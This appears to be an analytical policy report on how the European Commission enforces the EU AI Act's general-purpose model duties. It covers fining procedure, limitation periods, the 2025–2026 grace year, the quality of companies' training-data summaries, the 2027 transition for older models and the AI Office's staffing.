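Once the Commission opens proceedings, it must close them by decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. If the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on Tarn's model, the Commission must first hear that company's views. It can reopen the case if the systemic risks of the model change significantly, or if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Tarn could therefore face renewed proceedings if it gave a false answer that persuaded the Commission to drop the case.

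### The preliminary findings and the defence

If the Commission still believes that Tarn broke the rules, it must send Tarn its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The regulation provides for a written reply and mentions no oral hearing. The Commission sets the deadline, which must be at least 21 days. The March draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

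Tarn's reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. That is nearly 40,000 words, which leaves room for a detailed defence. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

Tarn can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings, so it may have to study the evidence and write its reply within the same three weeks. Tarn receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets redacted. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. These advisers must not pass on what they read. For instance, if the file contains a rival's test results, Tarn's outside expert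 can examine them but its engineers cannot.

This arrangement protects trade secrets and saves time. Without it, the Commission would have to agree on redactions with everyone who supplied a document before Tarn could prepare a full defence. Disputes can still arise, because Tarn's advisers have one week to ask for more documents to be shared with the company, and the supplier of a document can object to disclosure. If these disputes take too long, the Commission can use redacted versions instead to avoid "a disproportionate delay".

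### The decision, the appeal and payment

After considering the reply, the Commission can drop the case or fine Tarn. It does not need approval from the Board or the member states to impose a fine. Article 101 requires it only to inform the Board about fines "as appropriate".

Tarn then has two months to appeal to the General Court, the lower of the two courts in the Court of Justice of the European Union. The losing side can appeal to the higher court on points of law. An appeal does not by itself suspend the fine, but the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of immediate payment. Tarn could therefore keep using most of the money until the litigation ends, but it would bear the cost of the guarantee and interest and run some risk that the Court raises the fine.

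Once the decision becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine. Each step to enforce payment restarts this period, and the period pauses while Tarn has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement, so Tarn is unlikely to escape payment by waiting.

### How long the Commission has

The Commission can fine a provider only within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years begin when it stops. A misleading answer is usually a single act, so the period starts on the day the provider gives it. Failing to publish a training-data summary is a continuing breach, so the period does not start until the provider publishes one.

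Every investigative step restarts the five-year limitation period. The regulation lists requests for information, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings as examples. The Commission could argue that an informal compliance dialogue also counts, since "any action" for the purpose of an investigation is enough. A company could reply that friendly technical talks are not an investigation. The Commission can avoid this dispute by sending a short request for information.

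Restarting has an outer limit of ten years, twice the basic period. Time also stops running while a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice, and the outer limit moves back by the same amount. If the last investigative step came before any court case, the rule is:

latest date for a fine = the earlier of (end of breach + 10 years) and (last step + 5 years), plus time in court

Suppose Tarn carries out the missing tests on 1 January 2028, which ends the breach. If the Commission does nothing, it loses the power to fine on 1 January 2033. If it requests information on 1 June 2030, it has until 1 June 2035. A further step on 1 June 2034 would extend the deadline to 2039, but the outer limit is 1 January 2038. If Tarn then challenges a decision and the case takes two years, the outer limit moves to 1 January 2040.

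A company therefore gains almost nothing by dragging out court proceedings in the hope that the time limit will expire. The same rules put little pressure on the Commission to act quickly, and ten years is a long time in an industry where companies replace their leading models within months.

### Where a case can speed up or stall

Most of the deadlines in the procedure bind the company.

| Step | Time limit for the company | Time limit for the Commission |
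|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | None | Two weeks to decide whether to use its powers |
| Informal or structured dialogue | None in the rules | None |
| Request for information | Set by the Commission | None for sending it or assessing the answer |
| Model evaluation | Access by the date in the decision | None for finishing |
| Opening of proceedings | None | None |
| Preliminary findings | At least 21 days to reply | None for issuing them |
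| Decision on a fine | None | Only the limitation period |

The rules allow a case over a simple breach to finish in three or four months. If a company has published no training-data summary, for example, the AI Office needs no evaluation and little correspondence. It could send a request with a deadline of a few weeks, issue preliminary findings, wait 21 days for the reply and propose a fine to the Commission.

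Tarn's case would take much longer, because the AI Office has to judge how good the company's testing was. Tarn could slow the case down without openly refusing a request by answering on the last permitted day, asking for extensions with plausible reasons, supplying thousands of pages that prompt further questions, and disputing the technical terms of access. It is hard to punish an answer as "incomplete" when it is merely unhelpful, and without daily penalties, a few extra weeks cost Tarn no money directly.

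The Commission can limit these tactics by moving early to an evaluation, refusing extensions and skipping the optional dialogues. But it has said it prefers dialogue, and a Tech Policy Press report from July 2026 quotes an official who wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Tarn would gain the most time by appearing cooperative, because the AI Office decides when talks have failed and has no deadline for deciding.

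## The year when the duties applied but fines did not

The Commission could not take any of these formal steps during the grace year, from August 2025 to August 2026, so a company could break the law without facing a fine at the time.

### Why there was a gap

Article 113 created the gap but gives no reasons for its dates. The European Commission has since explained the gap mainly as time for providers to adapt. In its July 2025 guidelines, it accepted that companies might not manage every measure in the Code of Practice straight away. It also noted that outside model evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent.

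The Commission added to the difficulty by publishing the Code 23 days before the duties began, the guidelines 15 days before, and the template for the training-data summary only nine days before. The AI Office also needed time, and the Commission says the office used the run-up to August 2026 to build the structures and skills for enforcement.

Officially, companies still had to follow the rules. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that in July 2025, amid calls to pause the Act, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out both a pause and a "grace period". The guidelines state that the duties applied despite the lack of enforcement. The Commission expected any company that was training a model with systemic risk for later release to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025. Companies that expected difficulty complying were to explain how and when they would comply, and the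 Commission promised particular consideration to those that had never released such a model before.

The Commission described its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". Its AI Office held technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the supervision "very cooperative".

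EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access to their models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded. In May 2026 the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

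### Whether the Commission can still fine conduct from the grace year

Suppose a provider released a model in October 2025 without assessing its systemic risks, then assessed them in May 2026. The provider broke Article 55 for seven months, but the breach ended before the Commission could fine anyone. No court has ruled on whether the Commission can now fine a provider for such a breach.

The Commission would have some arguments for fining the company. The duty was binding throughout, and Article 101 covers a provider that "infringed" the rules, with no mention of when. The legislators had published the maximum fine in 2024, so the company knew how large a fine it could eventually face. The limitation rule also gives the Commission five years from the end of a breach, here until May 2031, but that rule only determines when a power to punish runs out, not whether the power covered the conduct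 in the first place.

The company has the better case. Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, no one may receive a heavier penalty than the one that applied when they committed the offence. The Court of Justice has applied this principle to the Commission's fines in competition cases, even though EU law does not class them as criminal. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Article 101 did not yet apply, so the applicable fine was zero. The Act's early publication does not help the Commission's case much, because anyone who read Article 113 could foresee a year without fines.

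The Commission probably cannot fine a breach that ended before 2 August 2026, and its guidelines also support that reading. They state that from that day the Commission will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which describes companies still in breach when its power to fine began. The guidelines do not bind the Court, but a company fined for a breach that had already ended could argue that the Commission had led it to expect no fine.

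The Commission can fine a breach that continued after Article 101 began to apply. A provider that released a model on 1 December 2025 and published no summary until 1 December 2026 was in breach for a year, and Article 101 applied for the last four months. The Commission must consider duration when it sets the amount. The company would count four months. The Commission might want to count all twelve, but that would in effect punish the company for the eight months before fines applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it treated those eight months as evidence of intent, since a company that has ignored a duty for that long can hardly claim to be surprised by it.

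The AI Office has already used its new powers to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by AI agents earlier in the summer, before August 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed its part in them, as 高 (2026) noted in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents.

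Asking a company about its old conduct is easier to justify than fining it for that conduct, because what it did in July can show whether its safeguards were adequate in August. A misleading answer given now is also a new breach, even if it describes older events.

A company that expected all this would have spent the least, while still appearing to follow the law, by ignoring the duties for most of the year and complying by 1 August 2026. The training-data summaries show the extent to which companies did this.

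### GPT-5 and the first missing summaries

The training-data summary is public and dated, and it must follow a fixed template, so outsiders can compare what companies did before and after the Commission gained the power to fine.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to publish the summary no later than the day it places the model on the market. In the template, the provider gives the size of the training data in very broad ranges, names the large public datasets and its web crawlers, and states whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data. The most revealing field is the list of websites the company crawled, which must include the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

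OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Euractiv journalist Maximilian Henning reported that month that the model appeared to have neither a training-data summary nor a copyright policy, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026). Uuk relayed the concern in September. If GPT-5 counted as a new model, OpenAI was in breach from the day of release.

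OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 did not count as a new model. If it was developed from the training run behind a model already on the market, it would belong to that model's lifecycle and have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders can rarely check whether this is the case. OpenAI cannot use the argument for GPT-5.2, which it placed on the EU market in December 2025, because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

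The problem went beyond one company. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the European think tank Open Future compared GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series, all released after the duty took effect. It found only a short passage on training data in each model's technical documents, and GPT-5's was a single sentence about public, partner and user data. It concluded that all three fell far short of the template. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice.

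Open Future suspected that the companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first while no one could be fined. It suggested they also had a second motive, which was that proper summaries could show that all the large developers train on much the same material, whatever they can get from the public web. Open Future had campaigned for a stricter template, so it was not neutral, but it quoted the companies' passages in full, so readers can see how little they contain.

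A systematic search in January 2026 confirmed the finding. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. A fifth document, from Microsoft, resembled the template, but Microsoft did not claim to have followed it.

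Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The Commission itself questioned whether the leading firms were complying, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, but it could do little more at that point.

### What changed around 2 August 2026

OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could fine the company. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July.

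On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published a new count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It reported 39 summaries, 38 of which the group had graded. The group judged that another 20 models, not counting those with a 2027 deadline, needed a summary but had none. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral now all had summaries. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with one.

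The average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The group uses the scheme from its January study, which splits the template into 242 questions. Each answer gets 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, weighted by the question's importance. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine the transparency grade, and those about accessibility and comprehension determine the usefulness grade. The evaluators average the scores within each part of the document, then across the parts, and convert the result to a letter. In January, a score of 71% earned a C+ and a score of 33% earned a D.

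A grade of C does not prove that a company broke the law. The scheme treats optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more, so a summary that meets the legal minimum can still lose marks. The group chose the weights itself. One person scores each summary and a second goes over the scores with the first, which is a less demanding check than having two people grade independently. Grades also depend on how a model was made. Bria, for example, scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail.

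The individual faults are better evidence than the letters, because anyone can check them. The group found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not say which version they used, so a publisher cannot tell whether its pages were included. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The group found several summaries only by accident, although the Commission wants them clearly visible on each company's website.

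OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" where the template asks for a list of domains. It names Common Crawl but not the version. The template provides yes and no boxes for whether the company has licensed data from rights holders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it.

By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without a summary. Its entries for the five companies of most interest here are as follows.

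| Company | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |

The count of Google's missing summaries may be too high. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the content would be identical for each, and Google publishes by model family. The group objects that models within Google's families differ too much to share a summary. The tracker doesn't list GPT-5's summary as either published or missing, so it does not settle that dispute.

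Signing the Code of Practice seems to have made little difference. Meta did not sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter, yet their summaries received about the same grades as those of the signatories. Shortly before enforcement began, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, similarly found that signatories scored 45% on documenting their training data and non-signatories scored 51%. The non-signatories probably scored higher because more of them release their models openly and have to describe them anyway.

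### What the summaries reveal about deterrence

The timing suggests that enforcement mattered. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are separate models, yet OpenAI dated their first summaries one day apart, in the last week before the Commission's powers began. The larger rise from January to August is weaker evidence, because the researchers also got better at finding summaries.

Companies may have needed time to learn the new template in the autumn of 2025, since they had seen it only nine days before the duty applied, but this explanation is less plausible for the following summer. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out that small teams had managed the task by January, so well-funded laboratories should have managed it too. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a project that trains on openly documented data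 has less to collect and faces less legal risk. But the finished GPT-5.2 summary is only seven pages long and much of it is general description, so it is hard to believe that learning to write it took seven months.

The date alone does not show which consequence the companies feared. On 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to demand documents and restrict models, and journalists were waiting to see who had complied. A company may have published mainly to avoid an awkward letter from the AI Office rather than a fine. The summaries are therefore evidence that enforcement as a whole has an effect, but we can infer little from them about whether a fine of 3% of turnover is enough, or whether 1% would have worked as well.

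Some summaries were still missing after the new powers took effect. Summaries made up 66% of the combined count of summaries and models judged to lack one in August, and 63% in December. This measure is rough, since one summary can cover several models and the group changed its lists over time. The December figure is probably too high, because it includes summaries for Microsoft models from 2023 that are not due until 2027, while the list of missing summaries contains no Chinese models. Still, the figures show no sign that companies hurried to fill the gaps once fines became possible.

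Anthropic, for example, has published summaries for its newer models but, by the group's count, not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, both released in autumn 2025. If the 2027 deadline does not cover those models, Anthropic is still in breach and the Commission can fine it. Anthropic either reads the rules differently or thinks a fine is unlikely.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, by contrast, had no summaries on the tracker in August, but all three did by December. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests in between, and those may have done more to prompt the summaries than the August date itself.

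Low quality has several possible causes too. The template is undemanding in places, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of the exact figures Open Future had wanted. OpenAI could also argue that categories are enough because the Commission's notice refers to describing domains in "a summarised narrative form". That defence would be weak, since the template calls for a list of domain names in the format "example.com".

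More likely, companies left out what could hurt them. Publishers would know whom to sue if companies listed the websites they had crawled. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. Filling in the harmless fields takes a company almost no effort and lets it claim that it has complied. Because every provider omitted the list, none stands out as an obvious first target.

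The same reasoning limits what can be inferred from the summaries about compliance with the safety duties. Suppose a summary costs €200,000 in staff and legal time, and the company's turnover of €40 billion makes its maximum fine €1.2 billion. Publishing is then worthwhile if not publishing carries more than a one in 6,000 chance of the maximum fine. If delaying a model by a month for more safety testing costs €200 million, the chance of that fine without the delay would have to exceed one in six for the delay to be worthwhile.

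## Models released before August 2025 and the 2027 deadline

Companies do not yet have to publish a training-data summary for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. How much this extra time helps them depends largely on when an updated model still counts as the old one, and the Commission's position on this favors companies.

### What Article 111(3) leaves open

Article 111(3), a single sentence, requires providers of models released before August 2025 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply with the obligations" in the Act by 2 August 2027 (European Union, 2024). It does not define "necessary steps" or specify whether providers must do anything before that date.

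The usual reading is that providers of models released before August 2025 have no obligations under the Act for those models until the 2027 deadline. The law firm Simmons & Simmons took this view in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), and the European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise treats the 2027 date simply as a deadline for compliance.

The wording could also be read more strictly, as requiring providers to start preparing before the deadline. Paragraph 2 of the same article, as originally adopted, applied the Act to existing high-risk AI systems "only if" their design changed significantly. Paragraph 3 has no such condition, and it sets a date for compliance without suspending the duties until then. Even so, the Commission would struggle to fine a provider for preparing too slowly, because a provider that complies by the deadline has evidently taken the necessary steps.

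The stricter reading could matter more for information requests. The European Commission might ask a provider how it is preparing an older model for 2027, then try to fine it for a misleading answer. The provider could object that Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance, and that it has nothing to comply with yet. So far the Commission has offered providers of older models help rather than pressure. In 2025 it told companies to notify it of models with systemic risk by mid-August, but this applied only to companies planning to release such a model after the rules began.

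### What companies do not have to redo

A company cannot go back and train an old model differently. The European Commission therefore accepts in its guidelines that providers of older models need not retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material (remove its influence from the trained model), in three situations:

- the provider cannot do so for actions it took in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available;
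- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training-data summary. If the summary has gaps, the European Commission also expects the provider to have made "best efforts" to find the missing information.

A frontier company could hardly argue that it cannot afford to search its own records, but it could more easily argue that the records no longer exist. A company that kept poor records before the Act may therefore have less to disclose than one that kept good records. The Commission has not specified what evidence it would accept.

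The exemption probably does not cover the safety duties. The Commission ties it to the copyright policy and the summary, and a company can test an old model for dangerous capabilities without retraining it. From August 2027, a provider that still offers an older model with systemic risk will have to assess and reduce that risk, just as providers of newer models must.

Microsoft has shown that companies can write summaries for old models. The AI Accountability Lab lists summaries for several of Microsoft's early Phi models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023. These summaries may not be very informative, though. The lab gave the one for Phi-4, released in December 2024, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest usefulness grade on its list.

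### When a later version keeps the 2027 deadline

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. It states in its guidelines that the 2027 deadline covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

| Case | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| The provider updates an older model | 2 August 2027 |
| The provider launches a new product from an older model's training run | 2 August 2027 |
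| The provider trains a successor from scratch | On release |
| Others keep downloading an older open-weight model | 2 August 2027 |
| Another company modifies an older model using more than a third of its original training compute | On release, but only for the modification |

Claude Opus 4.1 is probably an update. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4 from May. If both came from the same training run, Anthropic has until 2027 to make Opus 4.1 comply. The AI Accountability Lab nevertheless counts it among the models that lack a required summary.

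A company that updates its own older model keeps the 2027 deadline, however large the update. The Commission's draft guidelines proposed that a large enough modification would create a new model even if the original provider made it. The final version applies the compute threshold only to other companies, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Suppose a company used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model it released in early 2025, then spent another 6 × 10^25 improving it. The improved model would keep the 2027 deadline, although two thirds of its training compute came after release. An unrelated company that spent just over 10^25 operations modifying the same model would immediately have duties for its modification.

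A company has until 2027 to comply for a new product only if it placed a model from the same training run on the EU market before the August 2025 cut-off. If it finished training in June 2025 but first released the model in September, the duties applied from September. If it had sold access to an early version in the EU in July, it would have until 2027 to comply for everything it later developed from that run.

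A successor trained from scratch gets no extra time, even if it relies heavily on older models. GPT-5.2 is one example. OpenAI used GPT-5, its o-series models and the GPT-4 family to generate training data for it. In its template, the Commission asks providers to link to the training-data summaries of such models "where available", but OpenAI doesn't have to publish summaries for the GPT-4 models until 2027. A publisher trying to trace its work through GPT-5.2's training data may therefore have to wait for those summaries.

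Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but a company places the model on the market only once, so later downloads do not bring the 2027 deadline forward.

The Commission gives no minimum size for a large training run. A company that trains an older model on a vast new collection of text could describe the work as either further development or a new run. Distillation is also hard to classify, because the smaller model may have had a large training run of its own.

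The Court of Justice might also reject the Commission's approach. One of the Act's recitals states that companies can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and it does not exclude the original provider. A rights holder could therefore argue that a much-improved version first sold in 2026 is a new model that was not on the market before August 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) accordingly treats the guidelines as support for the provider's position, not as a complete answer.

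Before the guidelines appeared, Simmons & Simmons argued that modified versions of a model should share the original's deadline. Otherwise, a minor adjustment could trigger duties that did not yet apply to the underlying model, and the company would have to document changes to a model it had never been required to document. The argument is persuasive for small updates, but much less so when a company spends more on the update than on the original.

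As long as the guidelines remain in place, a provider that follows them has little reason to fear a fine. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it would have trouble punishing a company for relying on the Commission's own interpretation.

### Why GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary and Sol does not

How a company divides its models can affect its duties, and GPT-5.6 is an example. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 in three versions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship and Terra and Luna as lower tiers. Luna is meant for cheap, high-volume work, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna* compares it to the "nano" models in earlier families.

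OpenAI has published a summary for Luna, but the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) found none for Sol or Terra. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) classes Luna as a new model released on 9 July and lists its summary as last updated on 23 July.

The AI Accountability Lab suggests that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna is its base model. Luna seems unlikely to be the base, since companies do not usually build their most capable model from their cheapest one. Sol and Terra more likely come from the same training run as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. In GPT-5.5's summary, OpenAI states that the information also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Luna would need its own summary if OpenAI trained it separately. The same pattern appears in the GPT-5.4 family, where the lab's tracker lists a summary for GPT-5.4 Nano but none for GPT-5.4 itself. This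 explanation is a guess, because GPT-5.5's summary names no later model.

If Sol is a new model, OpenAI should have published a summary by 9 July 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine it since 2 August for not doing so. If Sol is a later version of GPT-5.5, the existing summary may be enough. OpenAI would have to update it only if it had trained Sol on additional data that changed the summary's content. Such updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

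Even then, OpenAI would not have fully followed the European Commission's instructions, which require a shared summary to specify clearly which models and versions it covers. A reader cannot tell from GPT-5.5's summary whether it also covers Sol.

Whether OpenAI calls Sol a new model or a version of GPT-5.5 matters less for the safety duties. In its guidelines, the Commission envisages more thorough measures before key decisions in a model's lifecycle, and launching a much more capable version would surely be such a decision. OpenAI would therefore have to assess Sol under either label.

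GPT-5.6 is too recent for the 2027 deadline, but a company could use the same argument to link a new release to a training run from before August 2025. None of the model duties would then be due until 2027, which is a bigger benefit than sharing a summary. Outsiders usually cannot check such a claim, but the AI Office can demand the training records. The AI Accountability Lab plans to treat models like Luna and Sol as separate, partly because of the risks they pose, but the Commission's test depends on the training run, not risk.

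### How much the transition still covers

Frontier companies replace their models so quickly that the extra time now covers little. OpenAI has declared GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra new models, not modifications. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September. Any OpenAI model from before August 2025 is therefore at least three generations behind.

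The AI Accountability Lab has also found summaries for newer models from all six companies below. By publishing them, the companies have largely given up the option to claim the 2027 deadline for those models, although a company can publish a summary before it has to.

| Company | Models from before August 2025 | Original form of release | Newer model with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3 | Hosted | GPT-6 Astra |
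| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Hosted | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 | Hosted, open weights | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, Llama 4 | Open weights | Muse Spark |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Hosted | Grok 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Open weights | DeepSeek-V4 |

A company that hosts an old model on its own servers can withdraw it before August 2027 instead of preparing documents for it. Article 111(3) doesn't mention withdrawn models, but the Commission would have little reason to pursue a company over a model it no longer offers.

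The transition matters more when new releases share a training run with an older model. Besides Claude Opus 4.1, the lab's list of models without summaries includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Veo 3.1. Judging by their names, these may build on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Veo 3, both released before the cut-off. Names are weak evidence, since a company can give a newly trained model an old name. Even if all three models have until 2027, 43 of the 46 would remain on the list.

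Open-weight models will remain relevant for longer because people can keep using copies even if the developer stops offering them. Meta may have the most work to do on such models. Its Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences have such thresholds. Meta will therefore owe all four basic duties for older Llama models that it still offers in August 2027. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, so the company may owe only a copyright policy and a training-data summary for it, unless the model carries systemic risk.

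The extra time therefore weakens the copyright and transparency rules more than the safety rules. The newest models are likely to pose the greatest risks, and most of them do not qualify for the later deadline. But authors and publishers may want to know about training that took place years ago, and companies do not have to publish summaries of it until 2027.

### Whether companies released models early to gain time

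Releasing a nearly finished model by 1 August 2025 instead of a few days later could give it and all its later versions two more years to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone during the first of those years, so the practical advantage came in the second, when the model would probably be out of date. Companies also had little time to plan around the rule, because the Commission settled its definition of a model's lifecycle only in July 2025. Under its earlier draft, a large update could have ended the extra time.

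The releases just after the cut-off suggest that companies did not consider it very important. On 5 August, OpenAI released its open-weight model GPT-OSS and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The companies could have tried to launch these models a week earlier to qualify for the 2027 deadline. Anthropic may have seen no need to hurry, since it could argue that Opus 4.1 shared the deadline of Opus 4. OpenAI may have expected to make a similar argument for GPT-5.

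No one appears to have shown that any company brought a release forward because of the Act. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but competition explains the timing just as well. Better evidence would be an internal document giving the Act as the reason for an earlier release, or a launch limited to the EU shortly before the August cut-off.

A company might also claim the later deadline for a model it had not released to the public by the cut-off. The Commission can treat essential internal use as placing a model on the market, so a company that used a model in this way in July 2025 and launched it publicly that autumn could argue that it had met the cut-off.

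## How likely a breach is to be found and pursued

A company that breaks the model rules pays nothing unless the AI Office learns of the breach and then acts on it.

chance of a penalty = chance of discovery × chance of action after discovery

Two kinds of breach can carry the same chance of a fine but need different remedies. If the AI Office learned of nine in ten missing training-data summaries but imposed a fine in only one in five of those cases, a company that published no summary would have an 18% chance of a fine. A careless risk assessment would carry the same chance if the office learned of only one in five but imposed a fine in nine out of ten of those cases. Hiring more people to test models would expose more careless risk assessments, but it would do little about missing summaries because the office would already know about most of them.

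### Staff and money

If the AI Office lacks the staff to pursue a model provider, no national regulator can do so instead. Reported figures for the office's staff on this work range from 36 to more than 140, largely because they count different groups.

The highest staff figure, more than 140, covers the whole AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave it in a parliamentary reply some time before enforcement began. She said over 40 of these staff were in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports both figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The lowest figure, 36, comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and covers the unit that evaluates frontier models. This is probably the same safety unit, and staff turnover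 or a different way of counting could explain the gap of a few people.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined staff of 71 in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. That leaves roughly 30 to 35 people for the compliance unit. About half of the AI Office's staff work outside these two units. A safety case against a frontier company would need both units. The compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, while the safety unit identifies systemic risks and ways to reduce them, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office*.

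The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, McNeil (2026) reported that the office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may well be the same posts. If so, many of the new staff will arrive only after the first cases have begun.

The think tank Pour Demain considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. As Christoph reports, it recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is more fairly compared with the 71 people in the two units, or about 110 after the planned hiring, than with the office's current total of 140. Even the units' headcount overstates the number who supervise models, because the compliance unit also works on the rules for AI systems, and the Omnibus has given the office more of those systems to oversee.

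Salaries also limit whom the office can hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found recent job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical employees at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, called the salaries good by the standards of almost any other sector, but not competitive for people with expertise in AI. Even if the office has the money to create its new posts, it might struggle to fill them with people who can judge a frontier company's safety tests.

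The office has some outside help. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos. For full model evaluations, the office can use the small pool of independent evaluators. Outside experts can add a lot of skill to a particular case, but they cannot take over the routine work of reading documents from dozens of companies, following up on the answers and preparing decisions that will survive in court.

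### What each source of information can reveal

The AI Office has several ways to learn of a breach, and some breaches are much easier to discover than others.

| Source | Breaches it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own incident reports | Serious incidents, security failures | The company judges what to report, and when |
| Complaints from the public | Missing summaries or copyright policies, crawlers that ignore publishers' notices | Outsiders cannot see internal documents |
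| Complaints from companies that build on a model | Missing or poor technical information | They depend on the provider they would accuse |
| Whistleblower tool | Skipped tests, weak risk assessments, hidden incidents | Few people know, and they put their careers at risk |
| Requests for information | Gaps in documentation, contradictory answers | The company writes the answers |
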